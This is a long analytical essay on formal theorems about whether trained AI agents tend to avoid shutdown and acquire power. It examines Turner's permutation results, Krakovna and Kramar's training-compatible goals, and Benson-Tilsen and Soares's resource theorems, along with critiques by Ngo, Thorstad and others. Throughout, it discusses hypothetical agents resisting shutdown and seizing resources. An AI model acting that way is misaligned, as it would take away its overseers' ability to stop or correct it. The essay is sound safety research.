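Turner's defence of his theorems relies on permuting a handful of feature weights. His original results permuted the rewards of individual outcomes, which mostly produces objectives that nobody would assign. A reader raised this problem in a comment on the 2021 essay in which Turner introduced retargetability. The essay's theorem about trained agents assumes a set of objectives closed under permutation, but the reader wrote that people tend to specify "natural" objectives, which are mostly continuous and depend on only a few parameters. Turner replied that he had meant to cover this in his list of limitations, where he conceded that the results do not account for how people express reward functions in practice.

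The reader still expected the basic argument to hold for most natural objectives, but did not know how far it would extend. A much stronger version of the objection is that if permuting a real task almost never gives another real task, then the majority is counted among tasks that nobody will ever ask for.

### What permutation does to a simple task

Suppose that a level of Pac-Man can end with 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 dots eaten, and that the designer gives one point per dot. The rewards for the five endings, in that order, are (0, 1, 2, 3, 4). There are 120 ways to assign these five numbers to the endings. One of them is (3, 0, 4, 1, 2), which a designer could specify only by writing out the list. Each extra dot changes the reward by the same amount in only two of the 120 assignments, the original and its reverse, (4, 3, 2, 1, 0), which rewards the player for eating fewer dots.

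Let A be the ending with no dots, in which the nearest ghost catches Pac-Man at once, and let B be the other four endings. In the full orbit, 24 reward functions make A the best ending and 96 make one of the endings in B the best, a ratio of four to one in favour of B. Of the two functions that follow a rule, one favours A and the other favours B. No designer is likely to choose the reversed function, so the realistic family contains only the other one, which favours B for reasons unrelated to permutation.

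"One point per dot" takes one line of code however many dots there are, but its permuted versions become extremely complicated as the number of outcomes grows. Whitley (2004), in *New Insights about No Free Lunch*, points out that it takes about log₂(N!) bits on average to specify one of the N! ways to assign N different values to N outcomes. For a million outcomes, that is about 18.5 million bits.

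### The precedent from optimization theory

Researchers in optimization had a similar dispute in the 1990s. A search algorithm looks for a good solution by trying candidates one at a time and seeing each one's score. In the first no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1995, David Wolpert and William Macready showed that all search algorithms that never retry a candidate perform equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of scores to candidates.

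Whitley gives a small example in which three boxes hold the scores 10, 5 and 0 in an unknown order, and an algorithm may open two and keep the higher score. Whichever boxes it opens, even if it uses the first score to choose the second box, it gets 10 in four of the six arrangements and 5 in the other two.

Whitley and Watson recount in *Complexity Theory and the No Free Lunch Theorem* that many researchers dismissed the No Free Lunch theorem. These researchers argued that the set of all possible functions doesn't represent real problems, because most of these functions are incompressible, meaning they have no description much shorter than a full list of their values. The complaint about Turner's permuted reward functions is nearly the same.

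In 2001, Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley proved a sharper version. All non-repeating algorithms perform equally well over a set of functions, on every measure of performance, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. If we drop the two arrangements in the example where the leftmost box holds the 10, an algorithm that opens the other two boxes always finds the 10, while one that opens the left and middle boxes finds it half the time.

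Closure is necessary for all algorithms to perform equally over a family. Suppose a family contains a function f but not g, a relabelled version of f. Algorithm a tries the candidates in a fixed order, and algorithm b uses a different order, chosen so that it gets the same sequence of scores on g as a gets on f. If an algorithm gets a point only for producing that exact sequence, a gets a point on f. Algorithm b could get one only on g, which is not in the family, so the two algorithms perform differently over the family.

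The measure in this proof is artificial, so a failure of closure supports only limited conclusions. Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, say that such a failure guarantees only the possibility of a "free appetizer". The theorem shows that algorithms differ on some measure, but not how much they differ or which is better on a measure anyone cares about. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) enumerated all 16.8 million ways to label each of the 24 orderings of four items 0 or 1. It reports that some groups of algorithms are more efficient than others on particular subsets of these functions, and concludes that the theorem can be a poor guide to restricted classes of problems.

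The precedent is relevant to power-seeking because it shows that a result about all functions can fail to hold for the functions people care about. But the sharpened theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition, while Turner and Tadepalli's result gives only a sufficient one. If a set of optimization problems isn't closed, algorithms must differ on some measure, whereas the tendency towards power may still hold for a family of tasks that isn't closed.

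### How rare closed families are

Igel and Toussaint also calculated how many sets of functions are closed under permutation, and their count applies directly to reward functions. Suppose there are d outcomes and m possible reward values. A closed family that contains one reward function must contain its whole orbit, so every closed family is a union of complete orbits. Relabelling never changes how many outcomes receive each value, and any two functions with the same numbers of each value are relabelled versions of each other. There is therefore one orbit for each way of dividing d outcomes among m values, and the number of orbits is

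C(d + m − 1, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Each orbit is either in the family or out of it, so the number of non-empty closed families is 2 to the power C(d + m − 1, d), minus 1. There are m^d reward functions altogether, so the number of non-empty families of any kind is 2 to the power m^d, minus 1.

With three outcomes and rewards of 0 or 1, for example, there are four orbits, which contain the functions with no 1s, one 1, two 1s and three 1s. These combine into 15 closed families.

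| Outcomes | Reward values | Reward functions | Orbits | Closed families | All families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 15 | 255 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 5 | 31 | 65,535 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 10 | 1,023 | 134,217,727 |
| 8 | 2 | 256 | 9 | 511 | about 10^77 |

In the top row, about one family in 17 is closed under permutation, and in the next row about one in 2,100. For eight outcomes and two reward values, Igel and Toussaint put the closed fraction at about 10^−74. As the number of outcomes d grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero double exponentially, provided there are enough reward values.

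### Why practical problems are not closed

Families closed under permutation could be rare and still be the ones that matter. Igel and Toussaint raise this possibility, but they believe that most real problems come with some notion of which candidates are neighbours, such as two designs that differ in one part, and that the functions people want to optimize respect it. Permutation does not preserve these neighbourhoods, because it can move any two candidates next to each other.

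Suppose, for example, that every function in a family gives neighbouring candidates similar scores. For the function with the widest gap between its highest and lowest scores, relabelling can make the candidates with those scores neighbours, so the new function jumps by the whole gap in one step. If the family limits jumps to less than that, it excludes the new function, so it isn't closed under relabelling. In the Pac-Man level, endings that differ by one dot are neighbours and their rewards differ by one point. Swapping the rewards for one dot and four dots gives (0, 4, 2, 3, 1), which jumps by four points at the first dot.

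The same holds for limits on ruggedness. A local minimum is a candidate that scores lower than all its neighbours. Suppose the candidates are strings of 0s and 1s, two strings are neighbours if they differ in one digit, and a string scores 1 if it contains an even number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Half of all strings are then local minima. Relabelling the strings can turn any function that gives half of them 0 and half 1 into this one, so a class that includes such a function but excludes all functions this rugged is not closed under relabelling.

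Few people would assign an AI system a task with such a jagged reward, so the argument transfers easily to assigned tasks. However, Igel and Toussaint present their two assumptions as beliefs about real-world problems and did not survey such problems. Some tasks also have deliberate jumps in reward. For example, a pass/fail test gives no partial credit to a program that is one character away from passing.

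Simplicity alone does not prevent closure either. Whitley's example is the needle in a haystack, a function that gives 1 to a single candidate and 0 to all the others. Each of these functions is easy to describe, and together they form a closed family. "Solve the Rubik's cube" is a needle function if the outcomes are the cube's final positions. There are about 4.3 × 10^19 positions, so 66 bits are enough to name any one as the target. Permuting this task gives "turn the cube to position X", which any engineer could specify. The permuted task is implausible only because hardly anyone wants a particular scrambled cube. If designers ask an agent to reach arbitrary targets, including targets that it can reach only by shutting down, the family of tasks is closed and the theorem applies in full.

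### What the count leaves out

The count gives every family the same weight. Igel and Toussaint say their conclusion holds "if F is chosen uniformly", which is like flipping a coin to decide whether to include each function. People instead pick tasks because they want the results, so the fraction of closed families doesn't show whether the family they pick is closed. Only the argument about structure is relevant to that question.

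The count also measures full closure, whereas Theorem 3.6 of the 2022 paper requires only enough relabelled versions of the members that favour A. With three endings and rewards of 0 or 1, a maximiser strictly favours the ghost under only one reward function, (1, 0, 0). Of the 255 families, 128 contain it. Only 8 of those 128 are closed, but 32 contain both (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which guarantees a two-to-one majority for survival. In total, 96 contain at least one of the two, which guarantees that survival is at least as common as death within each orbit.

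The looser condition is also rarely met in larger orbits. Suppose there are six endings with six different rewards, and the ghost is one of them. The orbit has 720 members, and 120 of them favour the ghost. Suppose also that a coin flip decides whether each member of the orbit joins a family. To meet the condition, a single permutation must carry every ghost-favouring member of the family to a survival-favouring member that is also in the family. For any permutation that moves the ghost's reward elsewhere, the chance of this is (3/4)^120, and there are 600 such permutations, so fewer than one family in a trillion meets the condition. Yet a typical family contains about 60 members that favour the ghost and 300 that favour survival, so the tendency almost always holds.

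In optimization theory, a claim about all algorithms on all measures needs full closure under permutation, but some narrower results need less. In *Focused no free lunch theorems*, Whitley and Rowe show that particular algorithms can perform identically over a set of functions that isn't closed. In the smallest case, two algorithms match over two functions. Similarly, a claim about one way of choosing and two sets of outcomes needs less symmetry than a claim about every way of choosing.

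The two fields also differ in how exact the symmetry must be. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, extends the theorem to functions with unequal probabilities. Algorithms then perform equally on every measure only if all functions in the same orbit are equally likely, and a randomly chosen probability distribution has no chance of satisfying this exactly. Turner's conclusion is an inequality, so it can hold even when the probabilities are somewhat unequal. In the orbit of (10, 5, 0), four members favour survival and two favour the ghost, so survival remains the likelier choice unless designers are at least twice as likely to pick each ghost-favouring member as each of the others. For ordinary tasks, designers are probably more likely to pick the members that favour survival, since they rarely reward an agent for dying.

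### Structure can make the tendency stronger

Removing symmetry from a family of objectives can also create a tendency towards power. In Turner's example with two moves, survival has no advantage when an objective can assign any number to each of the four histories, because swapping the two deaths with the two survivals turns every objective that favours death into one that favours survival, and vice versa.

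When objectives must ignore the agent's actions, the two deaths have equal value, but the two survivals can differ. For example, one allowed objective gives 0 to both deaths and 10 and 5 to the two survivals. Swapping the deaths with the survivals produces an objective that gives 10 and 5 to the deaths, which is not allowed because the deaths must have equal value. The family of allowed objectives therefore loses the symmetry that balanced death and survival.

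Turner made a broader version of this argument in an online discussion with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. He argued that reward functions usually add up over time, depend on what the agent observes, and are simple enough that the same method of earning reward works in many situations. An agent with such a method has reason to protect itself so it can keep using it. On this view, natural objectives favour power because of their structure, and a designer who moves away from permuted objectives may move towards more dangerous ones. Turner's argument is an informal one about typical rewards, without a proof, and it doesn't cover tasks that end once the agent has done them.

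The objection from structure therefore succeeds against one use of the theorems, because a majority over permuted rewards for individual outcomes does not imply a majority over the tasks people assign. But the objection does not show that assigned tasks favour shutdown, since losing the symmetry can shift the balance in either direction.

### Turner's reassessment

Turner later concluded that some of this work had little practical value, though for a different reason. His May 2023 note calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment" also appears at the top of his essay on feature-based rewards. He objected that the essay had confused reward with utility, meaning whatever an agent is trying to achieve, and did not mention closure under permutation.

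Reinforcement learning usually uses the reward to calculate how to adjust the network's parameters after each batch of experience. Behaviour becomes more likely if it earned more reward than expected and less likely if it earned less. After many such adjustments, the network need not aim at reward or be the best possible policy for the reward function. Turner warned that the essay would probably harm readers' intuitions unless they had first absorbed his later argument that a trained agent does not optimize reward.

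This criticism also weakens the objection from structure, which relies on the rewards people assign being simple, smooth and few. If the reward isn't the agent's goal, the agent's goals may not share these features. A simple reward might produce a network with complicated goals, or several training runs with the same reward might produce networks with different goals. The family of goals could then be closer to closed under permutation than the family of rewards, or further from it.

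### The exchange with Richard Ngo

Ngo made a related criticism in his discussion with Turner, asking how the agent was supposed to develop. He argued that a highly intelligent planner with no goals yet would probably come to want survival and resources if it were trained on a random reward function, while a randomly initialised neural network trained the same way would probably get stuck early in some mediocre behaviour and never form anything like a goal. Ngo thought people tend to imagine the planner, but real training starts from the random network, and people control which rewards it receives along the way.

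Ngo also called it misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He argued that the optimal human, measured by reproductive success, would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, and that this tells us nothing about how actual humans behave. Similarly, he said that he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for StarCraft but could still predict that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, would not take over the world.

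Turner replied that researchers often use training algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, and that an idealized problem is a sensible place to start. He compared his model to a physicist's spherical cow, which can be refined by adding the differences that matter. He conceded that the proofs cover only tabular methods, which store a separate entry for every state and which nobody uses for serious applications. Ngo answered that some simplified models mislead more than they help, and that Turner had not shown that his was useful. In his view, an optimal tabular policy is a cheat sheet rather than a skill, although the two look alike in very simple cases.

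Turner's best reply was that an idealized model can rule things out. He couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him force checkmate in two moves. In the same way, if people can see that most goals are easier to achieve by avoiding shutdown, a capable agent with one of those goals can see it too. This defence does not require the agent to be optimal, but the agent must have a goal, and it must be one that the theorem counts. Ngo challenged this assumption. He said that the goals agents learn may be very different from the reward functions used to train them, and that gradient descent might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan towards outcomes. Turner agreed that this was important but remained highly sceptical that the idealized theory made people's reasoning worse.

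He later changed his mind about optimal policies. In a comment added to the discussion, he wrote that Ngo had been "very right" and that ignoring him had been a serious error that made his own work much less useful.

### What Turner still defends

According to the same comment, the theorems remain interesting when applied to an agent's internal utility function, expressed in the concepts it uses to plan, rather than to optimal policies for a reward function. The mathematics is unchanged, since any numerical objective over outcomes can replace the reward.

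In his 2023 note, Turner also praises the 2022 paper for having "treated reward functions more realistically". Its approach lets researchers treat the reward as a setting of the training process, like the learning rate, and study how the trained agent's behaviour changes when the designer adjusts it. This doesn't require the agent to want reward. In the 2021 essay, Turner had proposed testing the idea by training agents in simulated environments on many reward functions. If reasonable changes to the reward rarely redirect the agents, any power-seeking they show doesn't come from the retargetability of training.

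The objection from structure still applies to this version, because someone has to choose which changes to the reward are reasonable, and the theorem in the 2021 essay assumed that the set of rewards was closed under permutation. If the theorems are about internal objectives instead, the condition applies to the goals that training could produce. Designers don't write those goals down, so we can't tell whether the condition holds from how simple their assigned tasks are.

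## The view that what matters is the goals training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, built a power-seeking theorem that accounts for Turner's point that a trained agent need not aim at its training reward. They fixed one training task and considered every goal an agent could have learned from it. If this set of goals contains enough relabelled versions of its own members, Theorem 3.6 applies to it, even if the designer only ever assigns that task. The simplicity of assigned rewards, which counted against the earlier theorems, would then not matter.

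### The goals that fit one training run

Krakovna and Kramar use a finite Markov decision process and split its states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. As in the earlier theorems, a goal is a reward function. A goal is training-compatible if the trained agent's action in every visited state is optimal under that goal.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, study nearly the same family of goals. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) uses the term "feasible set" for all the objectives that an observed expert may be optimizing. Even exact knowledge of the expert's policy does not narrow this set to one reward function.

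Krakovna and Kramar take their example from CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

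In the training levels, heading for the coin and heading for the end produced the same behaviour, so both goals were training-compatible. Langosco and colleagues pointed out that a third goal, running towards a tall wall, would also explain the agents' behaviour, but their further experiments favoured "move right". In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

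The definition allows many more goals than these. A training-compatible goal can give any reward to a screen the agent never saw, and the theorem depends on this freedom. One such goal rewards the coin in every training level but rewards standing still at the left-hand edge in levels where the coin is somewhere else.

### Swapping two rewards

Suppose that after training the agent reaches a state it has never visited. One action shuts it down by taking it to a terminal state, also unvisited, and every other action keeps it running. Krakovna and Kramar assume that all rewards are non-negative and that the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.

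They compare shutdown with recurrent states, states the agent can be sure of returning to, either by staying there or by going round a loop. Let V be the expected number of visits to a recurrent state from the new state onwards, with later visits discounted by γ. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward once, but it can collect the recurrent state's reward V times.

If γ is 0.9 and the agent can step straight into a recurrent state and remain there, V is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Under a goal that gives 50 to shutdown, 4 to this recurrent state and 0 to everything else, shutdown is worth 50 and staying on is worth 40, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth 4 and staying on is worth 500, so the agent stays on.

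If V is greater than 1, the swap turns any goal that strictly favours shutdown into one for which shutdown is not optimal. Under the original goal, the shutdown reward must be more than V times the recurrent state's reward, and therefore larger than it. The swap gives the larger reward to the recurrent state, which the agent can revisit, and the smaller one to shutdown.

This is why the theorem needs a high discount rate. If the agent first reaches a recurrent state on the tenth step and can return every fifth step, V is about 0.95 at γ = 0.9 and about 1.14 at γ = 0.91, and only the second value is high enough. As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit for every recurrent state the agent can reach, so eventually all of them qualify.

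Let n be the number of states that qualify. Each gives a different swap, which moves the shutdown reward to a different state. That state then has the highest reward of the n states, so two different swaps never produce the same goal. The first and third conditions of Definition 3.5 therefore hold. If the swapped goals also stay in the family, which is the second condition, Theorem 3.6 applies. Leaving ties aside, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit then avoid shutdown, which is 75 per cent for n = 3 and 99 per cent for n = 99.

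The true share can be higher. Suppose the agent can step from the new state into any of three states and stay there, γ is 0.9, and shutdown and these three states have the rewards 10, 5, 1 and 0 in some order. The agent shuts down only if the reward for shutdown is more than ten times the best of the other three. This happens in none of the 24 possible orders, so the share is 100 per cent. Any given goal with a positive reward on some reachable recurrent state makes the agent avoid shutdown when γ is close enough to 1, and this result does not depend on swapping rewards.

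Much of this strength comes from giving the shutdown reward only once. In the 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, a shut-down agent receives its reward at every step, and the swap can then fail. Suppose γ is close to 1, shutdown gives a reward of 6 per step, and the agent can visit a recurrent state worth 10 only every second step, with no reward in between. Shutdown averages 6 per step and staying on averages 5, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutdown averages 10 and staying on averages 3, so the agent still shuts down.

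### Whether the swapped goal still fits the training

Krakovna and Kramar argue that permuting the rewards of unvisited states should turn one training-compatible goal into another, because it doesn't affect the rewards the agent received in training. But their definition requires the trained action to be optimal, which depends on what the agent could have earned by doing something else, including things it never tried.

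Suppose that in one training state the agent has two actions. The trained agent takes the first, which leads to a visited final state with reward 1. The second leads to an unvisited state with reward 0. A third state, also unvisited, has reward 5 but cannot be reached from the training state. The goal that assigns these rewards is training-compatible, because the trained action earns 1 and the other earns 0. If the rewards of the two unvisited states are swapped, the trained action still earns 1, but the other action would earn 5. The trained action is then no longer optimal, so the new goal is outside the family of training-compatible goals.

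The proof's own swaps can do the same. Suppose the far-off state is the shutdown state and the agent rests forever in the unvisited state next to the training state. The agent can also reach this resting state from the new state, where its only other option is shutdown. Nothing leads back to a visited state, so the example meets all of the theorem's stated conditions. With γ at 0.9, V is 10 for the resting state and n is 1, so at least half of the goals in each orbit should lead the agent to avoid shutdown, ties aside.

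This environment has five states: the training state, the visited final state, the resting state, the new state and the shutdown state. There are 20 ways to assign them the rewards 5, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The trained action is optimal only if the visited final state's reward is at least ten times the resting state's, which with these numbers requires the resting state's reward to be 0. This leaves 12 goals compatible with training, and under all of them the agent gets no reward for staying on. Six of them assign the 5 or the 1 to the shutdown state, so shutting down is better. Under the other six, shutting down and staying on are equally good. The theorem therefore fails as stated.

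The argument works if we also assume that the agent can't reach any of the n recurrent states from any state it visited in training. Raising the reward of one of those states then doesn't affect any choice in training. The shutdown state can still be reachable, because the swap lowers its reward, and lowering the reward of a state that the trained agent never enters can't make another course of action better than the trained one.

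Krakovna and Kramar make only the reverse assumption, that the agent can't get from the new state to a visited one. Since the agent can reach all n recurrent states from the new state, the added assumption also means it can't reach the new state from its training states. Something outside its control has to put it there, as when the CoinRun experimenters gave their agents a new kind of level.

If only some of the recurrent states meet the added assumption, the result holds with a smaller n. For example, if the agent can reach 96 of the 99 recurrent states from its training states, only three swaps remain, and the guaranteed share falls from 99 to 75 per cent.

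A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning when a researcher has only recorded behaviour and can't experiment. The set of rewards that fit the behaviour depends on how the whole environment works, so the researcher can't determine this set from records that leave part of the environment out. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) proposes instead estimating the set of rewards that fit however the unseen part works and the set of rewards that fit for at least one way it could work.

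One could instead define a goal as training-compatible if it agrees with the rewards the agent received. The swapped goals would then automatically stay in the family. But the family would include goals that would have given the agent reason to leave its trained path during training, had it held them.

### The assumptions for coding and question answering

Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions and call for work on how likely they are to hold. The assumption that there are finitely many states and actions is easy to meet for software running on a computer with limited memory. The others are harder to meet for a system trained to write code until the tests pass or to answer questions.

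The first assumption is that the agent learns a goal at all. In the theorem, this means that its choices in new situations maximise some reward function over states, though the system doesn't need to store that function explicitly. But a question-answering system might choose good answers without its behaviour implying any ranking of states in which it is on or off. A coding system that plans over many steps is more likely to meet the assumption, because it has to prefer some states of the code to others.

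The second assumption is that training picks the goal at random, with every compatible goal equally likely. For the theorem, it would be enough for goals in the same orbit to be equally likely. Thorstad (2026) criticizes this assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He asks the reader to imagine coming across an unattended albino snake for the first time. Being able to steal the snake, kill it or use it to frighten children doesn't make a person less likely to walk away, since people already know what to do from earlier experience. He argues that trained systems also learn general features, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

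Results from CoinRun support him. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with a wider range of coin positions. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to go for it wherever it was. Training never included levels with the coin further left, so by the formal definition it left the agents' goals there open, and very few of the goals it left open involve coins. Langosco and colleagues also found that agents did much better when only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

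For a coding system, almost every new request is an unvisited state. If its goals in those states were drawn at random, it would handle ordinary new requests arbitrarily, which trained systems don't do. Shutdown might still be unlike anything in training, and then a system's behavior on ordinary requests would be weaker evidence of how it would respond to shutdown. Thorstad accepts as reasonable the worry that training may include too few shutdown requests, but notes that the theorem does nothing to show that this is the case.

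The next condition is that rewards are non-negative. A test that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure meets it, but a learned goal may include penalties, such as for computing time or annoying a user. Suppose that shutdown has a reward of −1 and a recurrent state with V = 10 has a reward of −2. The total reward is −1 for shutting down and −20 for staying on. If the two rewards are swapped, the totals are −2 and −10, so the agent shuts down either way. Adding 2 to every reward would make them non-negative, but it would also change the goal, because the agent would get an extra 2 for every step it stays on.

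A discount rate γ near 1 is more plausible for coding than for question answering. A system that works through fifty commands before the tests pass has to give weight to a reward fifty steps away. A system that answers one question and then stops never has to weigh a later reward against an earlier one, so a goal with γ near 0 fits its training just as well as one with γ near 1. Even for the coding system, training gives no evidence about how much it values rewards that come after the session ends.

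The last assumption is that the agent can't return to visited states. Whether it holds depends on how one describes the system's states. If a state is the full transcript of a session, the agent can never return to an earlier one, because the transcript only gets longer. But then it also has no recurrent states, so n is 0 and the theorem gives no result. If a state is the contents of the computer, the agent can revisit states, but it may also be able to return to ones it saw in training, for example by restoring the original files.

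The added assumption makes the coding case even harder. At each step the agent could type thousands of commands but tries very few, so many unvisited states are one command away from its training path. Suppose one such command starts a program that the agent can keep running forever. The swaps produce goals that put a high reward on this running program, and those goals aren't training-compatible, because the trained agent could have started the program and didn't.

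Shutdown must also be a state the agent never visited in training. Every training session for these systems ends, so if the model treats the end of a session and shutdown as the same state, the agent has already visited it, and the proof can't permute its reward. The theorem therefore applies only if the model distinguishes being switched off for good from finishing an answer.

### Later criticism and related results

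Krakovna and Kramar present their result as an argument about what trained agents are likely to do, which the earlier theorems did not establish. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, is unconvinced that this makes the theory less idealized. He notes that the result is mathematical, not experimental, and that it replaces the assumption of optimal behaviour with an assumption of training-compatible goals. Clark himself derives agents' incentive to weaken human control directly from goals that require the agent to keep operating, without counting goals.

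In his earlier paper on what the theorems do not show, Thorstad objected that Krakovna and Kramar establish a tendency to avoid shutdown, not to pursue power. In his 2026 criticism, he adds that they don't argue that the shutdown settings in their model are common, or that an agent in such a setting would be doing anything catastrophic.

Thorstad also objects to how the model describes shutdown. In his paper on instrumental convergence, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave. He aimed this objection at the 2021 theorem, but it also matters here because n is a count of states. Suppose that Dreamland has 99 states, that three recurrent states remain outside it, and that the agent can rest in any of the 102. If all their rewards differ and γ is close enough to 1, the agent settles in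 the state with the highest reward. If every relabelling is training-compatible, that state is in Dreamland in 99 out of 102 cases, or about 97 per cent.

Thorstad sees a dilemma in this. If the count is right, designers could deal with the danger by giving agents a Dreamland. If it is wrong because a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly, then counting relabellings equally is a poor way to predict what such an agent will do.

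A different line of work began from agents that accept shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), which cites Krakovna and Kramar, represents shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it has entered. It examines how fragile an agent's good behaviour is when the agent doesn't resist shutdown. That could matter more to a developer, who has one particular agent and wants to know whether it will behave the same way if circumstances change.

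Research on inverse reinforcement learning supports the idea that training leaves goals open. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that some kinds of behavioural data are too ambiguous to guarantee that a reward function inferred from them will work in an environment with different dynamics. But it doesn't follow that the goals consistent with the data are equally likely.

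Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out what an observer can conclude without assigning any probabilities. They assume that an agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment, but make no assumption about how it thinks those effects come about. An observer can rule out a decision in a new environment only if the same alternative is better than it under every internal model that fits the data.

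In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. After training, it has to choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. Two internal models that match the training data perfectly lead to opposite treatments for these patients, so the observer can't rule out either.

Their bounds depend partly on how common the new condition was in training. The more often patients already had that blood pressure, the more likely it is that the observer can rule a treatment out. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, by contrast, a state the agent hasn't visited is completely unconstrained, however similar it is to states the agent has seen. For an agent that could avoid shutdown, bounds of this kind might show that it won't, or they might leave both choices open, but they wouldn't show that three quarters or 99 per cent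 of the possible agents would avoid shutdown.

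## The view that power is useful whether or not objectives are symmetric

Theorems that count relabelled objectives need a family of objectives to count. Other arguments for power-seeking are about whether more resources or options would help an agent achieve a single objective. These arguments involve no relabelling, so their conclusions don't depend on whether a family of objectives is closed under permutation. They depend on facts about the environment, such as which resources the agent can reach and what it must give up to get them.

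Whether an agent should acquire resources can depend on its circumstances, even when its goal stays the same. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery shop as soon as possible. He argues that it has no need to hoard resources or improve itself, because that would only delay the milk. He is right if the quickest plan is to go straight to the shop. But suppose the trip takes 30 minutes on foot and 10 by bicycle. The agent should get a bicycle first if that takes 5 minutes, but walk if it takes 25.

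### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with a fixed goal will take resources. According to Thorstad, the other power-seeking theorems build on the 2021 model of Turner and colleagues.

In the model, the universe has a finite number of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent picks an action in each region and divides its stock of resources, which can include energy, machines and technology, among the regions. The actions available in a region depend on the resources assigned there, and some actions produce new resources that the agent can use elsewhere. Regions affect each other only through these resources. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and chooses the plan that maximizes the sum of these values.

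The agent is indifferent to a region if it values all the region's final states equally. Suppose it can take resources from such a region and recover whatever it used to get them, as with solar panels that generate more energy than it took to make them. If this uses only resources that an optimal plan leaves idle, then some optimal plan takes resources from the region. This result is weak because another optimal plan may leave the region alone. But if the extra resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could by any plan without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the region, since the agent loses nothing by disturbing it.

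A further theorem covers an agent that cares slightly about the region. In the milk errand, suppose the bicycle is in a neighbour's garage, and milk is worth 3 to the agent if it walks and 8 if it cycles. If the garage's possible states differ in value by at most 4, the agent gains 5 by taking the bicycle and loses at most 4, so every optimal plan takes it. If they can differ by 6, the theorem does not apply, and the agent may leave the bicycle where it is. If the agent has an equally good bicycle of its own, the neighbour's adds nothing, and some optimal plans do not involve the garage.

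Gallow's point about delay is harder to represent in this model because the agent acts in every region at once, so taking the bicycle does not delay the trip. A modeller can correct this by treating the agent's time as a resource. Whether the bicycle is worth getting then depends on how long it takes to get, as in the original errand.

These theorems hold for any objective that sums a separate value for each region's final state. Many assigned tasks also fit the indifference assumption, because feature-based rewards leave the agent indifferent to most of the world. The narrowness of such rewards counted against the permutation theorems, but it supports this argument.

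### Goals that stop needing resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their result with a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells. Each cell holds a 0, a 1, or an X if the agent has burned it. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy, which it can spend to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by region.

In an example with two regions of four cells each, the agent gives the first region no weight, and the second contains four 0s. Its best plan is to burn all four cells of the first region and use the energy to turn the second region's 0s into 1s. In a region it does value, the agent also turns cells into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0.

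The goal could instead be one in which a third or fourth 1 in the second region adds nothing. The model allows this because a region's value can depend on its state in any way. The agent can then reach the highest possible score without touching the first region, by burning two of the second region's cells and using the energy to turn the other two into 1s. It could also burn cells in the first region, but no theorem implies that it must, because the extra energy can't raise the score.

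Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude more broadly that intelligent agents will tend to seize all available resources. They note that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the average square metre holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. They argue that more plentiful energy in space would not protect the Earth, because an agent would take both unless collecting the Earth's energy took more resources than it yielded. This is a good argument for goals that more energy always helps achieve, but extra energy very quickly stops being useful for getting a quart of milk.

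They also concede that real systems can't compute the best plan, and that their model puts the agent outside its own universe, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. Their theorems concern resources and have little direct bearing on shutdown.

### Options that contain other options

An agent with a modest goal may still want to be more certain of achieving it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney measures power by the lotteries an agent can choose from. A lottery gives each outcome a probability. His agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

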